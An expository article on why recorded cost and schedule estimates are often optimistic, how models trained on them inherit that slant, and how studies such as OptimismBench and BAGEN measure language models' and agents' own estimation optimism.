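# Strategically Optimistic Estimates as Training Data

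## Recorded estimates, honest expectations and outcomes

Before a bridge, a software system or a student thesis gets under way, somebody usually writes down an estimate of what it will cost, how long it will take or what good it will do. These recorded estimates are often meant to win support as well as to inform. A low cost or a high benefit helps a contractor win a contract, a city get a grant or a department get its budget, so government and company files can hold numbers that are more optimistic than what their writers actually expected. The same files can be used to train statistical models that predict costs from tables, as well as the language models behind chatbots, and a model that learns to reproduce the estimates also learns their slant.

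### The Sydney Opera House

The government of New South Wales published a budget of 7 million Australian dollars for the Sydney Opera House. Work began in 1959, and the building opened in 1973, ten years late, at a cost of 102 million. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, call the 7 million figure a political budget, set low to get the project approved before an election. They also report that Kim Utzon, an architect and the son of the building's architect, Jørn Utzon, told Flyvbjerg that the published budget "was an eighth of the real budget for the building."

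Three quantities are in play here. Let E be the recorded estimate and Y the outcome, meaning what the work in fact cost (or took, or delivered). Let H be the honest estimate, the figure the author would have given with nothing to gain from the answer. Then

Y/E = (H/E) × (Y/H)

The left side is the overrun ratio, which for the Opera House is 102/7, or about 14.6. H/E measures how far the author understated their sincere expectation, and Y/H measures how far the outcome departed from that expectation. By Kim Utzon's account, H was 8 × 7 = 56 million dollars, so the factor for politics is 8 and the factor for honest surprise is 102/56, or about 1.8. (He put the real overrun at "only 100 percent", but his own numbers give 82 percent.) Since the factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the overrun between them, and on a log scale politics accounts for a little over three quarters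 of it.

The identity holds for any value of H because H cancels. It therefore helps organise the question, but answering it requires a value for H from another source, and people usually didn't record one.

Kim Utzon also has a stake in the matter, because the government blamed his father for the overrun. According to Flyvbjerg, in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), the controversy destroyed Jørn Utzon's career, but the fault lay with the premier, Joe Cahill, who deliberately deceived Parliament about the cost. An account in which the true budget was always 56 million would shift responsibility for most of the overrun from the architect to the politicians.

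Helen Pitt, a journalist who wrote a history of the building, gives a rival account in Michael West Media's *Sydney Opera House* (2018). She says the first figure, 3.5 million pounds (7 million dollars after Australia changed its currency), came from a small firm of quantity surveyors, who spent twenty minutes on it for the competition judges. Pitt calls it "a complete guesstimate" and stresses that Utzon never gave it. If the surveyors meant what they wrote, then H was equal to E, and the two factors become 1 and 14.6. E and Y are consistent with both accounts.

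Pitt's list of later estimates does not settle whether officials kept a realistic budget out of sight or never had one. The official figure was 9.76 million dollars in January 1959, 17.9 million in October 1961 and 48.3 million in July 1965, so it was still short of 56 million six years into construction. Cahill's motive is easier to establish than his private expectation. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors quote a later premier's report that Cahill told his people to make "such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this," but he could have said that without having any idea what the building would cost.

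The second factor, Y/H, also includes more than misjudgement. Part of it is honest surprise. According to the building's official history, Sydney Opera House's *Construction begins*, everyone had assumed that the site was sandstone, but it turned out to be loose, waterlogged sediment that needed some 700 concrete shafts nobody had budgeted for. The engineers also did not yet know what the roof would weigh. Another part comes from the client changing its mind. MIT's *Project Evaluation* (2011), a term paper by engineering students and so a modest authority, describes a government that first asked for two theatres and later for four, and it counts 695 amendments in the first phase of work alone. The 102 million is also a sum of dollars spent over fourteen years, unadjusted for inflation. A careful comparison would remove the effects of changed plans and prices before calling the rest a forecasting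 error.

### When the author believes the number

Y/H can be well above 1 even when nobody is lying. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the planning fallacy. People sincerely expect their own project to go better than similar past ones, even when they know how those went. Their examples were scientists and writers, as well as engineers estimating how long power-station repairs would take. They granted that wishful thinking sometimes plays a part, but observed that the error is frequent even where people are penalized for guessing low. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who guesses low does so to gain something.

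Their explanation distinguishes singular information, which is about the case at hand (this building, this site, this team), from distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out. A planner who uses only singular information takes what Kahneman and Tversky called an internal approach. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls this the inside view. The planner goes through the steps of the plan and adds up the time or money each should need. A planner who takes the outside view instead estimates from how long such projects usually take.

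Estimates made from the inside view tend to be optimistic, partly because small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds and nothing else goes wrong. If there are eight possible mishaps, each independent and with a 10% chance, a planner can dismiss any one of them as unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people are bad at judging such combined probabilities by intuition. They also thought that adding a margin for slippage rarely fixes the problem, because people start from the planned figure and adjust it too little.

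They suggested that the units of an estimate affect how an expert approaches it. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop starts breaking the job into components, but one asked by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget starts thinking about how budgets for such products usually fare. People may therefore find it easier to take the outside view of Y/E, the ratio of cost to budget, than of Y, the cost itself.

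*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how Kahneman himself fell for the fallacy. He was on a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum, and each member wrote down how long the work would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, that the rest had all taken at least seven years, and that the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had known enough to make both forecasts, but gave only the inside one until someone asked about other teams. This is one anecdote, and the base rate came from memory. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called it an informal survey that fell short of scientific standards.

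*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared students' predictions with outcomes. The interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the last semester of their honours thesis course, and asked them to predict as accurately as possible when they would hand in the thesis. The course coordinator then recorded the actual dates. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. The interviewer had also asked when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date. The averages somewhat understate the delay because they exclude four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

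No grant or contract depended on these answers, and the students had nothing to gain from them, except perhaps sounding organised. It is therefore reasonable to treat E as equal to H and to attribute the whole ratio, 55.5/33.9 or about 1.6, to honest surprise.

Predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who named later dates tended to finish later. The predicted dates were too early, but their order was quite accurate, so discarding them because of the bias would lose information. The bias also depends on how people arrive at the prediction. In a later experiment in the series, it disappeared when the researchers had people connect their own past experience with the prediction. In another, observers who predicted when somebody else would finish guessed too late.

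Theses are much smaller projects than opera houses. *Backward planning*, a later paper on predicted completion times, cites similar underestimates in personal, academic and work tasks, but this doesn't settle how much the planning fallacy explains underestimates by professionals who estimate tunnel costs.

### When the author has something to gain

The factor H/E differs from 1 when the author misstates the figure on purpose. Deliberately stating a favourable figure to win approval, funding or a contract is usually called strategic misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors describe it as a conflict of interest between a principal, who pays, and an agent, who proposes or does the work and knows more about it. Taxpayers, a state government, a city, its consultants and its builders form a chain of such pairs, and the figure can be misstated at each link.

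A builder wins a public contract by offering the lowest price. If the contract allows for renegotiation, the builder can bid below cost and recover the money later by overcharging for changes to the plan, which an experienced bidder knows are almost certain to come. A builder who bids the honest figure loses to those who bid this way.

Those who hold or seek a budget face something similar. A city that wants a railway competes with other cities for limited national money. A British planner told interviewers that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to pass them on, because everyone involved knows that high costs reduce the chance of funding. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), a senior consultant at one of the big accounting firms recalls another man's explanation of why cost estimates always came out too low: "if we gave the true expected outcome costs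 nothing would be built."

Clients and bosses can also press forecasters to change their estimates. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) summarises a study of American transit planning in which a young planner told the researcher Martin Wachs about her forecast for a light-rail extension. She had calculated that the line might carry two to three thousand passengers a day. An elected official told her to redo the calculation to show twelve to fifteen thousand, the number he thought a federal grant required. She refused, and he asked her superior to give the job to somebody else. The case is unusual because we know the honest estimate. Ridership is a benefit, so the pressure was to overstate it. Had the official's number been filed, later readers would have seen only that number, and the ratio of honest expectation to recorded estimate (H/E) would have been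 about a fifth.

All of this testimony comes from people who agreed to talk, and it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. Flyvbjerg thinks the practice explains most of the overruns on large public projects, but other researchers dispute that. The two mechanisms can also add up in a single estimate. A planner who privately expects 50 and writes 40 may already have been too optimistic in expecting 50.

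A selection effect can also make recorded estimates optimistic, even when every estimator is honest and unbiased. A funder who picks the lowest of several estimates will tend to pick one that is too low.

### What a model learns from

Here, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters using examples. Each example has inputs, such as a building's floor area, site and year, and a training target (or label), which is the quantity the model should predict. A loss function converts the gap between prediction and target into a penalty, and the training procedure gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty over all the examples.

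Training can push the same prediction down or up, depending on which column of the table someone chose as the target. Suppose the loss is squared error, a common choice, and a half-trained model outputs 50 million dollars for a building like the Opera House. If the target is the recorded estimate of 7 million, the loss is (50 − 7)² = 1,849, and training pushes the prediction down. If the target is the outcome of 102 million, the loss is (50 − 102)² = 2,704, and training pushes it up.

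Nobody chooses which column a language model learns from. The model first trains on an enormous body of text, predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The loss at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the training target is whatever the writer wrote. When a 1957 newspaper gives the cost of the new opera house as 3.5 million pounds, training raises the probability of "3.5" at that spot, and the final cost of 51 million pounds would count as a mistake there. Other pages do give the final cost, because the building is famous. For an ordinary school roof, the tender may be online while the final account exists only in private files.

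Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers show it examples of good replies, or they adjust its parameters towards replies that score well with people, other models or automatic checks. Whether this corrects an optimistic habit depends on what the scorer knows. A scorer who doesn't know the outcome can judge only whether a cost estimate looks sensible, and the files are full of sensible-looking estimates.

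Whether a model should learn E, H or Y depends on its use. A contractor who wants to guess what rivals will bid needs E, including its slant. An auditor who wants to know whether a promoter misled the ministry needs H. A funder who is deciding whether to build needs Y, or better, a range of values for Y with their probabilities. H would serve the funder less well, because even a model that learned it perfectly would reproduce the optimism in honest estimates. The Waterloo students were honest and still needed about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted.

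The recorded estimate E exists for nearly every project proposed for funding. The outcome Y exists for many completed projects, though often in another office's records and for a building whose plans changed after the estimate. The honest expectation H appears only occasionally, in interviews. The overrun ratio Y/E does not contain H, so a forecaster can correct an estimate from the record of finished projects without first deciding which estimates were dishonest. This is roughly how reference class forecasting works. A model can learn E from the files as they stand, but it can learn Y only after someone has matched the estimates with the results.

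## What a model learns when recorded estimates are its training target

Suppose a ministry has thousands of old funding applications and trains a model to predict the cost estimate E recorded in each one from the project's type, size and location. Given enough examples, the model will learn to predict the average recorded estimate for each kind of project.

Take three applications with identical inputs, in which the sponsors wrote 60, 70 and 80 million. The model has nothing to tell them apart by, so it must give all three the same prediction, m. Its average squared error is

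average loss = (variance of the estimates) + (m − average estimate)²

The variance is 66.7 whatever the value of m, so the loss is smallest when m equals the average estimate, 70. This holds even if projects like these turn out to cost 100 on average, because the formula does not include the outcome Y.

The same argument applies to every combination of inputs, as long as the model is flexible enough to fit each one and training finds the minimum loss. A less flexible model, such as a straight line, fits those averages as closely as it can. With other loss functions, the model still learns a summary of the recorded estimates, which is the median for absolute error and the geometric mean for squared error on logarithms.

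More data reduces only the random part of the error. Suppose the true cost is 100 and each estimator writes 80 plus a random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 15. If we average n independent estimates, the expected squared distance from the truth is 20² + 15²/n. A single estimate has a root-mean-square error of 25. Averaging 25 estimates reduces it to 20.2, and averaging 2,500 reduces it to 20.0. The remaining error is the bias of 20 that all the estimators share, so a larger panel doesn't remove it if everyone on the panel wants the project approved.

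### A constant tilt and a learned rule

The degree of optimism can vary between authors. Suppose a type of project costs 100 on average, regardless of how it is funded. Sponsors competing for funds report 70, while those with assured funds report 95. Each group accounts for half the projects in the files.

If the funding route is among the model's inputs, the model learns to predict 70 for the first group and 95 for the second. Without that input, it learns to predict their average, 82.5. The table compares the two models on held-out estimates (ones kept back from training), which is the usual test, and then on the true average cost.

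| Model's inputs | Prediction, competing sponsors | Prediction, assured funds | Typical error against held-out estimates | Typical error against average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the funding route | 70 | 95 | 0 | 21.5 |
| Leave it out | 82.5 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |

The model with the extra input predicts held-out estimates perfectly. Its predictions of actual cost are 30 too low for one group and 5 too low for the other. Its average absolute error on cost is 17.5, the same as the cruder model's, but its root-mean-square error is larger. Anyone choosing between the two by their accuracy on held-out estimates would therefore pick the one with the larger root-mean-square error on cost.

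The cruder model has learned to predict too low by the same amount for everybody, so multiplying its predictions by 100/82.5, or about 1.21, corrects them. The other model has learned the rule for when to misstate. The same correction changes its predictions to about 85 and 115, leaving one group too low and making the other too high. The cruder model's constant error also doesn't affect the ranking of projects, whereas the other model makes projects from competing sponsors look cheaper than equally expensive ones from other sponsors. A funder who used that model to rank applications would reward the sponsors who understated most.

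Deleting the funding column may not be enough, because other columns can stand in for it. Suppose 90% of one department's projects are competitive applications, which are in the first group, and another department has the opposite mix. A model that knows only the department will learn 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 95 = 72.5 for the first department and 92.5 for the second, a difference of 20 compared with the original 25.

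A model can learn to produce low estimates without having a motive. A sponsor submits a low cost estimate to win funding, and a model trained on such estimates learns to predict lower numbers for projects that compete for funding. It would learn the same pattern if competitive projects really were cheaper. The estimates alone can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to look up what the projects actually cost.

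### Models that predict an expert's figure

The Texas transportation department has engineers estimate a price for each item in a highway contract, such as a cubic yard of excavation, and uses the estimates to judge contractors' bids. In *Develop an Interactive Unit Price Estimation and Visualization Tool*, Shahandashti, Yasar and colleagues (2025) built machine-learning models to predict these estimates. They begin by comparing the engineers' prices for Portland cement in Dallas with reported market prices and warn that the gaps could make project estimates highly biased, but they still use the engineers' estimates as the training target.

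The researchers' data covers 13,398 estimates from March 2022 to September 2024, and they built models for eight common items. The inputs include local economic conditions, the number of bidders and the engineers' own estimates from one, three, six and twelve months earlier. The researchers tested the models on the latest three months of data, which they had kept out of training. For backfill, the neural network's average error was 0.24, evidently in the natural logarithm of the price, so it typically missed the engineer's figure by a factor of about 1.27. For mobilization, the cost of getting crews and equipment to the site, the factor was about 1.9.

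The report also compares predictions with bids on a few projects. For a bridge maintenance contract in Tarrant County, the engineers estimated the watering of vegetation at $26 per unit and the model predicted $28.98. That was a good prediction by the standard used in training, but the bid was $60. Estimates can also be higher than bids. For traffic barriers and signs on a bridge in Runnels County, the engineers estimated $9,609 a month, the model predicted about $6,917, and the bid was $5,000. So the engineers' figures aren't always optimistic, and a handful of items can't establish a general bias. They do show that a prediction's error can be very different when measured against the bid instead of the estimate.

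A model trained on a department's recorded estimates could reasonably draft an estimate in the department's usual style or flag a price that looks like a typing error, but it can't show that the usual prices are right.

Schedules raise the same problem. In *CONSTRUCTA*, Zhang and Yang (2025) describe a system they developed with Intel for scheduling the construction of semiconductor factories. They took experts' schedule of 4,340 activities, hid some of the entries and had language models fill them in. The system looks up definitions and construction manuals, and also gives the model the activities before and after the one in question. The researchers then trained a smaller model on experts' preferences to guide the larger one.

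For start and finish dates, the score rose from 8.4% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and little context to 37.3% with the full system. For details such as an activity's area and discipline, it rose from 3.1% to 82.2%, mostly because of information about neighbouring activities. These are substantial gains at reconstructing a schedule, and they could help a planner fill in missing entries. But the hidden entries, which the paper calls ground truth, came from the schedule itself. If an expert allowed ten days for a job that always takes fifteen, the realistic finish date counts as a mistake because it doesn't match the expert's estimate.

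Zhang and Yang report no comparison with the actual finish dates. Planners update live schedules as work proceeds, so some of the "current" dates in the data may be close to the real ones, but the scores don't separate those from dates that were still plans. Training on experts' preferences doesn't show whether estimates match actual durations either, unless the experts know how long the jobs took. It could also strengthen a shared habit of leaving too little time.

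### Tender prices

A tender price is closer to an actual payment than an engineer's estimate is, and public databases contain far more tender prices. García Rodríguez, Rodríguez Montequín and colleagues (2019), in *Public Procurement Announcements in Spain*, used 58,337 Spanish tenders to build an estimator of award prices, the prices buyers accept when choosing a supplier. Rahman and Hlinska (2026), in *EU Public Procurement Contract Value Prediction*, used the contract values in European award notices. They started with 13.3 million records, removed those with missing values or contracts above 100 million euros, and fitted their models to a sample of 10,000. The cut-off adds to the limits of the target by excluding the very large projects where overruns are most notorious.

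Column names can mislead. The target in TU Dortmund's *Bid2Win*, a 2025 prediction contest, is called "Final_Price_EUR", but it is the price at award, when bidding has ended and the work may not have started. The inputs include the estimated price, the type of procedure and whether the tender has EU funding. These are sensible inputs for predicting an award, but a model could also use them to learn a rule like the one in the 70 and 95 example. If such a rule exists, learning it would improve the model's score in the contest.

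Bidders have reasons to submit a figure other than their expected cost. *Keynesian Beauty Contest in Morocco's Public Procurement Reform* (2025) reports that, according to professionals, firms bidding for Moroccan service contracts focus mainly on winning and less on what the service will cost them to produce. This is informal testimony about one market, but where it holds, a model trained on bids largely learns to predict what firms think will win.

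Baek and Lee (2025), in *Predictive modeling of low bid deviations in US transportation infrastructure projects*, analysed 2,915 historical bids from Louisiana and found that the number of bidders, construction investment and material costs were among the most influential factors in their model. More competition could lower a bid in at least two ways. Firms might accept smaller profits, which saves the buyer money. Or the winner might more often be a firm that underestimated the work or plans to recover its losses through later changes, in which case the buyer may lose some of the saving. A model fitted to award prices learns the combined result of these effects.

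The prices of individual items can mislead even when the total is reasonable. Suppose a contract calls for 100 units each of two items, and both cost $10 a unit. A contractor who expects the quantity of the first item to grow can bid $14 for it and $6 for the second, and the total is still $2,000. If the first item grows to 150 units, the contractor receives $2,700 instead of the $2,500 it would have received by bidding $10 for both. A model trained on the item prices would learn $14 and $6 for items that each cost $10.

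This practice is called unbalanced bidding. *Evaluation of Unbalanced Bidding on Highway Projects* (2026) examined 52 road-resurfacing contracts in Texas and found some imbalance, but too little evidence to call it systematic. These findings are a reason to check item prices, but not to assume that all of them are distorted.

Predicting tender prices is a legitimate use of a model trained on them. The predictions can help a supplier decide whether a contract is worth competing for and help a buyer anticipate offers. *AI-Assisted Game Theory Approaches to Bid Pricing Under Uncertainty in Construction* combines machine learning with a model of competitors' behaviour to help contractors choose winning bids. For these purposes, the strategic part of a bid is useful information, and removing it would make the model worse.

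Using such a model to plan a budget is harder to justify. The South Carolina Department of Transportation (SCDOT, 2024) describes a tool, trained on bid data, that produces early cost estimates for road widening, bridge replacement and intersection projects. A bid usually reflects a firmer commitment than a figure in a funding application, and it may be the best record a department has in a convenient form. But to estimate what it will end up paying, a department also needs to know how much contracts grow after the award, which a database of bids doesn't contain.

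### Story points

Many software teams estimate the size of a task in story points. A team might give a small repair 3 points and a new feature 13. *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes the points as unitless and specific to a project, so 5 points in one team needn't mean the same amount of work as 5 in another. Teams often choose them through planning poker, in which members discuss a task and converge on a number. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) notes that this process can introduce biases.

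Some advocates like story points because they aren't promises about time. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) repeats the advice that they "make sure that nobody expects a certain feature on a certain date." The same guidance tells teams to guess how many points they can finish in their first sprint (a short, fixed period of work) and afterwards to use the number they actually finished, called velocity. If a team gives every task half as many points as another team would, its velocity is also half as high, so its forecasts come out the same. A constant bias in story points is therefore harmless in this system, but forecasts can be wrong if the team understates some tasks more than others, such as those a manager especially wants.

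Researchers have used story points as training targets for a decade. *A deep learning model for estimating story points* (2016) used tasks and their points collected from public issue trackers. *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022), which replicated a later version of that work, acknowledges that estimates for single tasks can be affected by the expert's subjective judgment. A model that reproduces those estimates perfectly will also reproduce that judgment.

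Shetty and colleagues tested four language models from 2025, two of them lightweight, on tasks from 16 projects. They gave each model a task's title and description and asked for a number of points. The best average correlation with the developers' points was 0.38 without examples from the project, compared with 0.33 for the better of two earlier models that trained on 80% of the project's data. The best average rose to 0.45 when the researchers added five examples chosen to cover the project's range of points.

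A correlation measures whether high predictions go with high ratings. Multiplying all the predictions or all the developers' ratings by 0.7 would not change it. That's reasonable for a scale with no fixed unit, but it means the test cannot detect a bias that scales every estimate equally. The test also cannot detect whether a model has learned the team's habit of understating certain tasks, because the reference is the developers' own rating and copying the habit would raise the model's score. The five examples probably helped by conveying how the team uses the scale, but they could also convey its habits.

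These models are suitable for suggesting a first number in a planning meeting or helping a new member learn the team's scale. To turn points into a cost, someone has to compare them with what the work consumed. *ACEM* (2026), a method for forecasting the cost of software written by AI agents, does this with the formula

tokens = story points × tokens per point × complexity weight

where the organisation has to calibrate the last two quantities. Suppose an average 8-point task uses 400,000 tokens, so that there are 50,000 tokens per point. If the team had always called such tasks 4 points, calibration would give 100,000 tokens per point and the forecast would be the same. As with velocity, the calibration absorbs a constant tilt, but a single constant can't undo a rule that makes some tasks look smaller than others.

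### What language models learn from documents

Predicting text gives a slightly different result from predicting a number by squared error. If half the documents in a given context give a cost of 70 and half give 95, a language model's average loss (−log p, as before) is lowest when it gives each figure a probability of one half. It doesn't learn to write the average, 82.5, which appears in none of the documents. It doesn't learn to write 100 either, unless documents in that context contain it.

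The context a model uses to predict text includes the type of document. A funding proposal and a post-completion audit may describe the same bridge in the same way but give different costs. To predict both well, a model has to continue "The applicant requests support for a bridge with an estimated cost of" with the kind of figure applicants write, and "The auditors found that the final cost of the bridge was" with the kind auditors report. If it put the realistic cost into the proposal, its loss on real proposals would go up.

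A language model can learn the rule for when to misstate an estimate in much more detail than a model with a few columns of data, because a proposal contains many clues to its author's situation, such as the name of the grant scheme, references to rival bids and a section on why the project is good value. Removing one of these clues would leave the others.

The same training can teach the model something about outcomes, because it includes audits and newspaper stories about overruns. Asking the model for the number an auditor would report might therefore help, but for an unbuilt bridge, the answer is still a guess about what audits of such bridges tend to contain. Auditors may also choose projects that have already gone wrong, in which case the guess could be too high.

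An ordinary question to a chatbot, such as "What would it cost to replace this bridge?", is neither a proposal nor an audit. Suppose the model treats it as a mixture of the two. If the relevant texts contained nine proposals estimating 70 for every audit reporting 100, and the model weighted them equally, it would give 70 a probability of 90%. These proportions are hypothetical, and it is only a conjecture that proposals and announcements outnumber reports of final costs in real training data. One reason to think so is that sponsors propose many projects that they never build. Another is that an announcement often gets wide coverage when a final account doesn't. However, overruns also make news, and people write about the worst ones for decades.

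Post-training then changes how the model responds to a plain question, so we couldn't determine how optimistic its answer is even from an exact count of the documents. We have to measure the models' own estimates. Developers can also teach a model which sources to trust, but they need actual outcomes to compare with the sources' estimates.

### When model estimates enter the records

A model trained on people's estimates can later be trained on its own predictions if people use it to write new estimates. Shahandashti and colleagues gave the Texas transportation department their models, code and spreadsheets of predicted prices for engineers to use when pricing future work. If an engineer copies a predicted price into a new estimate, that price enters the department's bid records, the source of the models' training data. The next version of the model could then use the price both as a target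 and, through the columns for earlier estimates, as an input. The researchers describe the handover but not what the engineers did next, so this loop is an inference from how the system works.

Copying alone doesn't make estimates more optimistic, but it can make them slow to change. In the earlier example, sponsors write 70 for work that costs 100. If prices rise by 30%, the work costs 130, and sponsors estimating on their own would write 91. If 80% of them copy the old model's 70 instead, the average recorded estimate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 91 = 74.2. A new model trained on those records predicts 74.2, and if the same share of sponsors copy that, the next average is about 77.6. After five rounds, the average is still only about 84.

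The optimistic bias can also grow if the model is retrained on estimates that its predictions influenced. Suppose that competing sponsors treat the model's prediction as the going rate and each submit an estimate 5% below it. The average falls from 70 to 66.5 in the first round and to about 54 after five, even if the cost of the work hasn't changed. Contractors who use models of past bids to choose winning prices could produce a similar decline, although a firm that has to do the work at the price it bids has more reason to stop than a sponsor who can ask for more money later.

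Meanwhile the model's test results would improve. If 80% of the held-out estimates were copies of its predictions, it would match those exactly, whatever the projects actually cost. The copies would also undo the benefit of averaging, because random errors largely cancel when different people make separate estimates, but every copy of a prediction has the same error.

Language models can have the same effect less visibly. An office manager asks a chatbot to draft a budget for a grant application, keeps most of the figures and submits it under the organisation's name. If the application later appears online, a developer may collect it as training data, with nothing to show that a model produced those figures. Offices could prevent some of this by recording each figure's source when they file it. The source would be hard to reconstruct later, because a copied figure looks the same as one that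 somebody worked out.

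## How optimistic language models' own estimates are

To learn how optimistic a chatbot's answers to plain questions are, researchers have to ask it for estimates and compare them with each other or with actual outcomes.

### Separate questions about success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, ask a model two separate questions about the same invented scenario. In one of them, a student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes but finds some topics less familiar than others. The model gives the chance, from 0 to 100, that the student passes. Asked separately, it gives the chance that the student doesn't pass. The two answers should add up to 100, and the score is the amount by which they miss:

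score = chance of success + chance of failure − 100

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72 and 20 for this student, which gives a score of −8. Cho and Koshiyama average the score over all the scenarios and call a positive average optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

They wrote 60 scenarios, ten each about studies, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and projects at work, and tested 16 models from eight companies on them. Fourteen models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic, while Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. Translating the scenarios made little difference. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages.

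The score measures how inconsistent a model's two answers are, not how far they are from actual outcomes, because nobody can look up whether the student passed. A model that gives a new restaurant a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure gets a perfect score of zero, even if most such restaurants close.

The score also doesn't reliably distinguish optimism from pessimism, because it adds the two answers and is the same if they are swapped. A model that gives success 80 and failure 40 scores +20, but so does a model that gives success 40 and failure 80, which most people would call pessimistic. The paper's opening example, a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15 and would count as pessimistic.

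Cho and Koshiyama give each of six models' average answer to each question, from a pilot with five runs, so the answers can be combined differently. The last column below averages the success answer with 100 minus the failure answer to get a single estimated chance of success for each model.

| Model | Average answer, success | Average answer, failure | Score | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
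| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The scores span about 21 points, but the combined chances span only 5. Sonnet, which scores as a pessimist, has a slightly more hopeful combined estimate than Haiku and Gemini Pro, which both score as optimists. Haiku's positive score comes entirely from the failure question. So the positive scores seem mostly to reflect a tendency to overestimate the chance of whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama notice this in GPT-5.4-mini and call it compound overclaim, but by their figures the term fits GPT-5.4 just as well.

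Comparisons with real outcomes give some evidence of the same tendency. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models' forecasts with the outcomes of yes-or-no questions. The error on each question is the model's probability of "yes" minus the result, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average error was positive for all three models, and when a model gave a probability of about 50%, the event usually happened less often than that. This isn't optimism about projects either, because a "yes" can be bad news as easily as good news. It can still make a project look better than it is, because a sponsor is more likely to ask "Will we finish on time?" than "Will we be late?" Asking both questions and combining the answers, as in the table, would remove this effect.

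### What changes the score

In one of Cho and Koshiyama's controls, 15 extra items gave the probability in the question, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. Every model repeated the given figure, as one would hope, and the tilt disappeared. This rules out the explanation that the models simply mishandle the negative wording, and suggests that the tilt arises when a model has to come up with the number itself.

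In the other control, Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this. Its average answer fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 after rounding, which they describe as about a third of its +10.0 score. The fraction is rough because the score adds two answers and would fall by 7.2 if both fell by 3.6. They tried the warning on only one model.

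Context had a larger effect than the warning. When Cho and Koshiyama added either an encouraging or a discouraging sentence to a scenario, the estimates for the two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a founder with ten years in the industry probably has better prospects than a beginner. But an applicant chooses which sentences go into a proposal, so a chatbot that reads only the proposal gets the encouraging ones.

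Post-training matters too, and this result bears most on where a tilt comes from. Some developers publish both a base version of a model, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat version, which has also had post-training. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven such pairs. The chat version scored lower than the base version in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and higher in all four from Meta's Llama family, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Of the other two pairs, Google's Gemma-2-2b rose by 53.5 points and Mistral-Small-24B fell by 2.8, although only 11% of the Mistral base model's answers were in a readable format. For the two larger Llama base models, the readable share was about 60%.

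Post-training moved Qwen3-4B from +0.4, which is almost perfectly consistent, to −15.5, so it did more than correct an excess. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the split arises because Llama's reward scheme favours helpfulness and Qwen's favours truthfulness, but they haven't tested this hypothesis.

A chat model's score is therefore weak evidence of what it learned from its training documents. The base versions' scores are better evidence. Six of the eleven were above zero and five below, ranging from −33.7 to +16.1. If optimistic documents pushed every model in the same direction, one would expect the scores to be more consistent. This evidence is still limited because small base models answer questions erratically and the score is a poor measure of optimism.

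### Budgets

Estimates can be checked more directly with agents, because what an agent actually uses is easy to record. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, let five models work on tasks without a budget limit and logged what each run used. They then replayed each run, stopping at each step except the last to ask the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible.

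The models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, answered questions that took several searches, fixed bugs in real software and managed a simulated warehouse. The budget was in tokens for the first three tasks and in dollars, weeks and storage space for the warehouse.

The models' estimates of remaining budget were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of five models and four kinds of task. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models were the closest to balanced. On tasks that could be finished, the models' ranges contained the true figure at most half the time. For the software faults, they did so between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after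 using 60% of the budget.

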